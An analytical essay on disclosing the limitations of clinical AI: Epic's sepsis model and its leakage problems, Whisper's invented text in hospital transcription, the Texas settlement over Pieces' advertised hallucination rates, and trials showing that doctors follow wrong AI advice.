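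Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the record contains less information early in a stay and any model would struggle. The researchers therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Over the last of those steps, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. A crude subtraction suggests that more than half of Epic's drop came from the difficulty of early prediction. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), co-author Jenna Wiens suspects that the data encoded clinicians' own judgement, which fits the rest of the drop. Whatever the cause, the model gave nurses no useful warning before a doctor acted.

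### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said each hospital has to choose its own balance between missed cases and false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

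The last point is fair, and a hospital with a well-staffed response team might accept 181 alerts to reach 5 patients. The complaint about the threshold is weaker. Kamran and colleagues report that the hospital's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for real alerts, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and the model already missed two-thirds of them. It could not have raised the AUROC, because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

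Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy. It told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the full formula and inputs, and that accuracy measurements and training details were on a website for customers. Such disclosure is more useful to hospitals that have already bought the software than to those still choosing, and it leaves outside researchers with little to check.

In 2024 Epic also told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, that published studies had linked the original model to 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and to patients getting antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The mortality figure comes from a before-and-after comparison. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that this comparison has a high risk of bias, partly because a hospital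 that starts looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care stays the same.

### The redesigned model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before use. These changes address much of the earlier criticism.

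The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model locally. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases excluded |
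|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds don't transfer between hospitals either. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases using Emory's threshold of 37.

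The last column reflects Epic's own statement that the model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if the result of a complete blood count is not yet available. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. Those patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so an alert system that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

Epic's own figures are now much more accurate. In a Microsoft Teams meeting, it gave Wong and colleagues an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and found that 20% of alerts were correct at 60% sensitivity. Epic had reported 14% to 20%, so it had supplied a figure that a hospital could use and that was about right.

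The leakage also seems much smaller. Wong and colleagues still found AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC did not fall when the researchers excluded scores recorded after a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, though it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded those recorded after the first lactate test. In both studies, Sepsis-3 as applied counts only patients for whom a doctor eventually ordered cultures or antibiotics, so the results don't cover patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

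The model's measured accuracy can still depend on the choice of measure. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local training on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts. Judged by each patient's highest score, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and raised 6 false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead checked the scores hour by hour for whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they also muted alerts for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals do, it fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm can mute a later true one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the burden of alerts, so a hospital would do well to test that setting before adopting it.

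None of these 2026 studies measured whether the new version saves lives.

### Known, discoverable and local limits

Epic knew some of the original model's limits from the start because they followed from its use of billing codes to define sepsis and clinicians' interventions to date its onset. A developer should tell its customers such facts and explain their consequences. A hospital manager who reads that "onset" means the first intervention may not realise that the model has learned to predict what doctors already suspect. The first-hour limit of the new version is a better disclosure, since a hospital can respond by speeding up blood counts or having nurses screen new arrivals.

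Epic may not have known that the original model's scores predicted sepsis no better than chance before doctors acted, but it could have found out. Kamran and colleagues needed only stored scores and the times of doctors' orders. If the duty covered only what a developer already knows, as the FDA's recommendation on limitations does, it would reward developers for not testing. The duty should therefore include tests that the advertised use plainly calls for, such as checking that an early warning comes early, if the developer can run them at reasonable cost. It can't include every conceivable test, because no developer could then sell a product.

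Other limits depend on facts only the hospital has, such as how fast its laboratory works and who answers the alerts. Epic could not have told Michigan in advance that a threshold of 14 would catch 60% of its cases. A developer can still explain which local conditions matter, avoid presenting its own results as a forecast, and let the hospital run the model silently first, storing scores without showing them to staff, as Mass General Brigham did.

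This leaves a lot of work to hospitals, and many don't do it. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a survey of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models. Only 61% checked accuracy locally, with lower rates at rural hospitals and those serving poorer areas. The developer could at least give these customers results from similar hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. One hospital would struggle to see that pattern alone, but a developer with 170 customers can look for it more easily.

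When hospitals publish such results, the developer learns of limits it could not have found by itself. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations were still running the original model in August 2025, although it did worse than its successor on every measure at all four sites. Whatever Epic knew when it released the original model, it now has good evidence that the model performs poorly, and it has a duty to tell those customers plainly how much worse it is than its successor.

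## Whisper and Pieces: two AI tools for hospital notes

Epic both developed its sepsis model and sold it to hospitals, so it could tell them directly what it knew about the model. With software that writes clinical notes, one company's speech-to-text model often transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, and another company's product turns the transcript into a note for the patient's record. OpenAI had advised against high-risk uses of Whisper, its popular speech-to-text model, but hospitals came to depend on products based on it. Pieces Technologies, which summarised patient records for Texas hospitals, advertised fewer than one severe error in 100,000, which the state's attorney general considered probably wrong.

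### OpenAI's advice

OpenAI released Whisper, its speech-to-text model, in September 2022. Anyone can download it, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets companies modify it and sell products built on it. In the model card, *Whisper*, OpenAI recommends against use "in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where inaccurate text could do serious damage. It also urges users to test the model thoroughly in their own setting before deploying it.

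The card also discloses that Whisper's output may include text that nobody spoke, which researchers call a hallucination. OpenAI hypothesizes that this happens because the model transcribes the sound while also predicting the next word from its general knowledge of language.

This is more useful than the vague safety sections that Chae and colleagues found on many model cards, because OpenAI names a specific failure. The card also warns that the problem is probably worse in languages with little training data. But it doesn't give a rate for invented text or mention long pauses in speech, which researchers later linked to the problem. The card advises against high-risk uses, but the licence doesn't forbid them. The wording also leaves room for a company to argue that writing down a conversation is not making a decision, even though the next doctor will make decisions based on the note.

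### How often Whisper invented text

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured the problem using interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group did not. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments averaging ten seconds. They ran each segment through OpenAI's online version of Whisper in the spring of 2023, then ran it again.

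The researchers transcribed every segment twice because invented text tended to change from one run to the next. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", the first transcript continued with softened butter in a mixing bowl and the second with sticks dipped in egg wash. Software picked out the segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more than the person had said. The researchers then checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total. The method missed any invented text that was the same both times, so the true rate was probably higher.

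The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Half of those contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. In one, the invented text added a "terror knife" and several killings to a story about a boy and an umbrella. Made-up names, relationships or health conditions, probably the most dangerous kind of invention in a medical record, appeared in 13% of all the transcripts with invented text. False authority, such as a video presenter's sign-off or a link to a website, appeared in 8%.

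Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia, in 1.7% of their segments compared with 1.2% for the comparison group. The gap remained when the researchers matched the groups on characteristics such as age, race and education. Pauses seem to explain part of it. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the others, and segments with a larger share of silence were more likely to produce invented text. The gap matters for hospitals because they treat many people who have had strokes, which can cause aphasia.

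A rate of 1.4% sounds low partly because it applies to ten seconds of speech. A 15-minute medical visit contains 90 such segments. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of producing invented text, the chance of at least one invention in the visit would be 1 − 0.986⁹⁰, or about 72%. This estimate is rough, since the recordings were interviews rather than medical visits and inventions may cluster in particular visits. But a hospital manager who heard "about 1%" might easily think 99 visits in 100 would have no invented text.

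OpenAI improved the model during the study. When the researchers reran the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. The researchers attribute the improvement to updates OpenAI made in late November.

### How Whisper reached the clinic

Nabla sells an assistant that drafts notes from medical visits. Its *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* (2023) explains why the company chose to build on Whisper. Nabla compared several speech-to-text systems on everyday sentences and on short sentences with medical terms, which its employees dictated. In English, Whisper had the lowest word error rate (11.4%) and the second-lowest error rate on medical terms (26.7%), after Microsoft's Azure. Nabla then trained Whisper further, partly on its own recordings, and reduced these rates to 10.2% and 19.6%.

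Neither the word error rate nor the medical-term error rate is good at detecting invented text. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In a 1,000-word visit, a model that gets 100 words wrong has an error rate of 10%. So does a model that gets 85 wrong and adds a 15-word sentence about a drug nobody mentioned, though the second model is far more dangerous. The medical-term error rate is the share of spoken medical terms that the model failed to transcribe correctly, so an invented drug doesn't affect it. Nabla's article doesn't report a rate for invented text or mention OpenAI's advice.

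In October 2024 the Associated Press (AP) published *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an investigation of Whisper's use in hospitals. It reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, had started using Nabla's tool. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. The tool erased the original recordings, for what Nabla called data safety reasons. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, pointed out that this prevents anyone from catching errors by checking the transcripts against the recordings.

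Users elsewhere had often found invented text. A University of Michigan researcher found it in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings, a plausible rate given how long meetings last. The AP reported no case of a false note harming a patient, but such cases would be hard to find because medical visits are confidential. The AP's investigation is also not fully independent of *Careless Whisper*, because Schellmann co-wrote both and the Pulitzer Center helped fund both, as the AP disclosed.

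### Nabla's reply

Nabla (2024) responded two days later. It said it had spent three years and $5 million training its own model, based on Whisper, on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. Other software turns the transcript into a note, splits the note into individual facts and checks each one against the transcript and what is known about the patient. The doctor who conducted the visit then reviews the note while the conversation is still fresh. Nabla argued that keeping every recording by default would create more privacy problems than it solved, so it lets clinicians store a recording if their employer allows it and the patient agrees.

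The privacy argument is reasonable, and the doctor's memory is a real safeguard. The automatic check is weaker. It can catch a fact that the note-writing software made up, but not a drug that the speech model invented, because that drug will also be in the transcript. Nabla also said that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue, but users can only report the errors they notice.

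*Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, a follow-up by Raison and Humeau, tested Nabla's model on the 187 segments from *Careless Whisper*. Human reviewers found no invented text. This is good evidence that Nabla had removed those errors, but much weaker evidence of how often its model makes new ones, because *Careless Whisper* had selected segments on which one version of Whisper made mistakes. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies had also produced no comparable errors on these segments. Even if the segments had been a random sample, zero errors in 187 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, which is higher than Whisper's original 1.4%. A hospital would need to know the rate on new medical visits, including those with long pauses or patients who have trouble speaking.

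### Where the warning disappeared

OpenAI's recommendation against high-risk use of Whisper weakened before it reached any hospital. In Microsoft's online catalogue of AI models, *openai-whisper-large* replaces it with the advice that Whisper "should be used with caution in high-risk domains", which a hospital would read as permission. ChatGPT wrote the summary containing this advice. IT Brew's *Over 40 health systems are using allegedly error-prone OpenAI transcription tool* (2024) attributes similar wording to OpenAI itself.

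Nabla, however, knew about the problem. It said it trained its own model because of Whisper's "well-documented limitations". That followed the safety engineers' rule of improving the design before relying on a warning. But the only instruction to clinicians that it describes is to review and edit each note before exporting it, so the specific warning seems not to have reached them. A general instruction like this gives a doctor no reason to look harder at what the software wrote after a long silence, or at the note for a patient with aphasia.

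Nabla could reply that its model no longer has this weakness and that the warning is out of date. In that case, it should publish the results of a test on medical visits. OpenAI also bears some responsibility. It told the AP that it was continually working to reduce hallucinations, but by then outside researchers had produced figures it could have added to the card, along with the finding about pauses. Doctors can act on that finding far more easily than on advice to avoid high-risk domains.

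### Whisper in 2026

Whisper remains in wide use, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), and it still produces invented text. Researchers now often test it on clips that contain no speech, where any text at all is an error. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of such clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% on a different set of clips, which fell to 27.3% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity as it ran. The 1.4% that Koenecke and colleagues found earlier came from recordings of people talking, so these higher figures don't show that Whisper has got worse.

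The defect can also spread. Other developers have trained speech models on Whisper's transcripts, and OpenAI trained large-v3 partly on 4 million hours of audio that large-v2 had transcribed. The problem is no longer specific to OpenAI, as Koenecke and colleagues thought it was in early 2024. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech despite its name, tested four other systems on recordings of noise, and they produced text for 25% to 36% of the recordings. The researchers' own model did so for 4.5%, so developers can greatly reduce the problem. A hospital that avoids products built on Whisper should still ask about invented text.

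### The error rate that Pieces advertised

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 (also 0.001%).

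Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated and, on 18 September 2024, announced a settlement. He alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said its rate was accurate. In a statement reported in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it accused Paxton of misdescribing the settlement. The company said the agreement did not mention safety and dealt only with how it reported hallucinations on its own severity scale, which it had developed over several years because the industry had no common one. Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024)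 notes. The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a company's formal promise to the state, so no court decided whether the figures were wrong.

### How one product can have many error rates

Both sides could believe they were right, because an error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error and what the number of errors is divided by. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 summaries, each with 20 statements, and find 2,000 invented statements, each in a different summary.

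| What counts as an error | Number found | Share of summaries | Share of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any invented statement | 2,000 | 2% | 0.1% |
| One that could change treatment | 200 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| One likely to cause serious injury | 20 | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| One likely to cause serious injury that the doctor also missed | 2 | 0.002% | 0.0001% |

The developer could truthfully advertise an error rate of 2% or of 0.001%. A hospital deciding how carefully staff should review the summaries needs the first row, because staff must find all 2,000 inventions to be sure of catching the 20 worst. The last row depends on how careful the doctors are, so it would be a poor guide for a hospital whose doctors have less time.

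The number of summaries checked also matters. In an earlier announcement, Pieces Technologies said it was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries "generated". If a company generates a million summaries, checks 10,000 and finds one severe error, it has found one per million generated but one per 10,000 checked. Only the second figure estimates how often the errors occur. Low rates also take a long time to verify. To be 95% confident that severe errors affect fewer than one summary in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding any, which would take 15,000 hours at three minutes each.

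People also disagree about how severe an error is. In a trial at Stanford University (2026), doctors gave feedback on 100 AI-written summaries for patients leaving hospital. One doctor thought a summary was likely to cause moderate harm because it mentioned a switch to oral antibiotics but not that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment. Independent reviewers decided that the same summary posed no risk. The error was an omission, so it would not have been included in a hallucination rate. Doctors found omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

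Pieces was therefore right that the lack of a common scale was a difficulty. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to classify errors in AI-written medical summaries. Companies still use their own scales, including Abridge, another maker of note-writing software, which sets out its definitions in *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*. Even without a shared scale, a developer can publish its definition next to its figure.

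### What Pieces agreed to disclose

The settlement requires roughly that. If Pieces advertises a metric for its AI products, it must state clearly what the metric means, so a hospital could see whether "severe" covers every wrong drug or only errors likely to kill. Pieces must also disclose how it calculated the figure, which should show who looked for errors, how many summaries they checked and what denominator the company used.

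A separate term requires Pieces to tell customers about known or "reasonably knowable" harmful uses of its products. This is broader than the FDA's draft guidance, which calls for disclosing only known limitations. If Pieces could easily discover that its summaries are unsafe for deciding which drugs to stop, it can't excuse not telling customers by saying it never checked.

These terms run for five years, although Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could cancel them on request after one year. Pieces can keep its own scale under the terms, which don't bind its competitors.

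The duty to tell customers about harmful uses would also have helped in the Whisper case. A company that built a medical product on Whisper would have had to consider whether long pauses or patients with aphasia made its notes unsafe, and tell hospitals if they did. The rules on advertised metrics would not have affected OpenAI's card, because OpenAI gave no rate for invented text.

The Pieces figure reached customers and the Whisper warning did not, partly because a vendor benefits from repeating a number that makes its product look safe and has little reason to repeat another company's advice against using the technology. The number can also do more damage than the missing warning. A doctor who never hears about Whisper's weakness may still check the note out of caution, but one who believes that severe errors occur once in 100,000 summaries has a reason to stop checking. Yet a regulator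 would find it harder to pursue the missing warning as misrepresentation, because every company involved may have avoided saying anything false.

### Enforcement since 2024

Investors have brought many of the later complaints about misleading claims about AI. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), an article by the law firm Cooley, cites 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025, 7% more than in 2024 and more than twice as many as in 2023. Such suits can deter exaggeration, but they compensate shareholders and do not give a hospital the correct error rate.

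Cooley expects the risk for companies to grow because new state laws require them to disclose more about their AI systems. Lawyers and regulators will be able to compare those disclosures with what the companies tell customers and investors. A company that reports a 2% error rate to a state and advertises 0.001% to hospitals would have to explain the difference.

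## Trials in which doctors received wrong AI advice

Nabla defended its note-writing software partly by pointing out that a doctor reviews every note. That defence works only if doctors notice the errors. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors wrong advice that came from an AI system, or that the doctors believed did, and measuring how much worse their answers became. In one trial, wrong advice lowered doctors' scores even though they had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to judge the models' output critically.

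### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups of 22. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each patient. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and planted serious errors in three of the six for the other.

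The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), sets out the scoring. Physicians earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors, as one would expect if the wrong advice ruined only some answers.

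These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because they include three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on each case with a planted error was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read a wrong recommendation.

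The trial appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the result can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than no advice.

### What the training left out

These physicians knew much more about the weaknesses of language models than a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" would have told them, and they were free to ignore the advice. But they had no way to know which three recommendations were wrong. A developer that tells a hospital only that its model sometimes makes errors gives the staff less information than these physicians already had.

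Every physician in the trial received the training, so the trial did not test the training's effect. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points instead of 14. The trial therefore does not prove that such training is useless, but it does show that a large loss can remain afterwards.

The trial also did not test a specific warning, such as that the model often confuses two particular diseases. No developer could have issued one, because the researchers had invented the errors. Other experiments have varied the warning.

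### Two studies from 2023

Two older studies used medical images and did not involve chatbots. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points.

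The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. For the biased model, the heatmap highlighted signs of old age that are irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density. The accuracy of participants who saw the heatmap still fell by 9.1 percentage points. This was 2.3 points better than with the biased advice alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

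A heatmap is hard for a busy clinician to interpret, because the clinician has to work out what the coloured bones represent and then realise that the model was relying on age instead of the lungs. The result weakens the idea that a professional who can see the basis of a recommendation can check it. Congress relied on that idea when it exempted some decision-support software from FDA review. A sentence saying that the model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80 would need much less interpretation, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test one.

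In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects doctors from wrong AI advice. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

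| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did 37 points worse when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists did not rate the same mammograms without suggestions, so some of the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate anyway. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged this limitation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

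### Errors that the AI made by itself

Planted errors may not resemble those of a real product. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using the mistakes of a commercial system from Lunit. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with the system's marks on them. The set included 14 cancers that the system had failed to mark. The median reader found 71% of these (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

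These are errors of omission. Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on the cases with missed cancers slightly less often with AI than without it, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. That seems a small change to explain such a large loss. Readers may also have looked at some cancers and dismissed them because the software had left them unmarked.

But the readers sometimes overruled the system. In 14 women without cancer whom the system had wrongly marked, they gave the correct all-clear 39% of the time with AI, up from 21% without it. The software showed a suspicion score beside each mark, so a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Taib and colleagues conclude vendors should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. But adding marks slows reading, since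 a case with four or more took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for a case with none.

Taib and colleagues could measure the harm from wrong advice because the same people had read the same images without AI. A study without such a baseline can exaggerate the harm, since cases that are hard for an AI system are often hard for doctors too. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI tool was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong, but even without the tool they would probably have got some of the latter cases wrong.

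*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a trial in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with suggestions from an assistant built on GPT-4o and some without. When the assistant was wrong and the doctor could see its suggestion, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). The researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the other consultations, hidden from the doctors. When the hidden suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 19 of 47 consultations (40%).

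Most of the agreement with wrong advice therefore seems to have come from doctors and software making the same mistake independently. After adjustment, seeing the suggestion raised agreement by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in this small study. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### AI advice that helps on average

The best evidence in favour of AI advice comes from real patients. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

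Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Doctors later found cancers that screening had missed in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 of every 1,000 in the other. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its target of showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. AI support also reduced the radiologists' workload.

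The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, which puts the later cancers at about 82 with AI and 93 without. Even if the difference of 11 is real, it is a net figure. The AI may have prevented 11 missed cancers and caused none, or prevented 31 and led radiologists to overlook 20 they would otherwise have found. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities because no woman went through both kinds of screening.

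Language models have also improved doctors' average results. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them in France (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026). Doctors who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI.

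Bentegeac and colleagues also report results from the Pakistani team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. In that trial, physicians with a language model scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%. Physicians who received planted errors in the later trial scored 73.3%, so they may still have done better than they would have without AI, though comparing scores from two separate trials isn't conclusive.

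In the kidney trial, doctors got more cases wrong by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. GPT-5 alone got 77.1% of the cases right, a much higher share than the doctors it was helping. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor corrected it in only 85 of 178 cases. Doctors changed only one right answer to a wrong one after a wrong suggestion.

Bentegeac and colleagues present this as one case in 69, but the 69 appear to include every answer that was right at first, and GPT-5 presumably gave the same answer in most of those cases. The rate among doctors who saw wrong advice must be higher, perhaps several times so, but one case is too few to estimate it.

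### How a net gain can hide harm

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report enough detail to calculate the gain and the harm in the same experiment. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 written questions. After each answer they saw the response of an AI system, along with passages from guidelines and a textbook that it cited, and could change their minds. The system was built on the language model Llama-4 Scout, and all its errors were its own. The published counts imply this breakdown:

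| | Decisions | Right before advice | Right after advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) | +104 |
| AI was wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) | −17 |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) | +87 |

Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points overall and fell by 18 on the questions the AI got wrong. The average improved because the AI was right seven times as often as it was wrong. In general:

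net change = (1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *h*

Here *e* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *g* is the gain in accuracy when it is right, and *h* is the loss when it is wrong. With the unrounded figures from the table, the net gain in accuracy is 0.875 × 16.1 − 0.125 × 18.5, or 11.8 points.

The net change reaches zero when *e* = *g*/(*g* + *h*), which is 47% here. If physicians kept reacting in the same way, the AI could be wrong on almost half of all questions before its advice lowered average accuracy. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise an average benefit for a product that does part of the job very badly. If this system were wrong in 60% of cases of some rare skin disease, physicians would do about 5 points worse on that disease with the AI than without it. A clinic that specialised in the disease would be better off without the system, but could not work this out from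 the average.

The break-even point depends heavily on the product and its users. Jabbour and colleagues measured a gain of 2.9 points and a loss of 11.3. With effects of that size, a model biased for more than a fifth of patients would do more harm than good.

The table also allows a rough estimate of what a warning could achieve. A perfect warning, which made physicians ignore the AI on exactly the 92 questions it got wrong, would save 17 answers. But the physicians also used the AI's advice to correct 110 wrong answers, and a vague warning that made them half as willing to accept good advice would prevent 55 of those corrections. A warning that doesn't specify where the system is weak can easily do more harm than good.

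Counting answers this way gives them all equal weight, but correcting several rash diagnoses does not make up for missing one melanoma. The patients who benefit from the AI are also different from the ones it harms. If the developer knew about the weakness, the average benefit is a poor excuse for not disclosing it.

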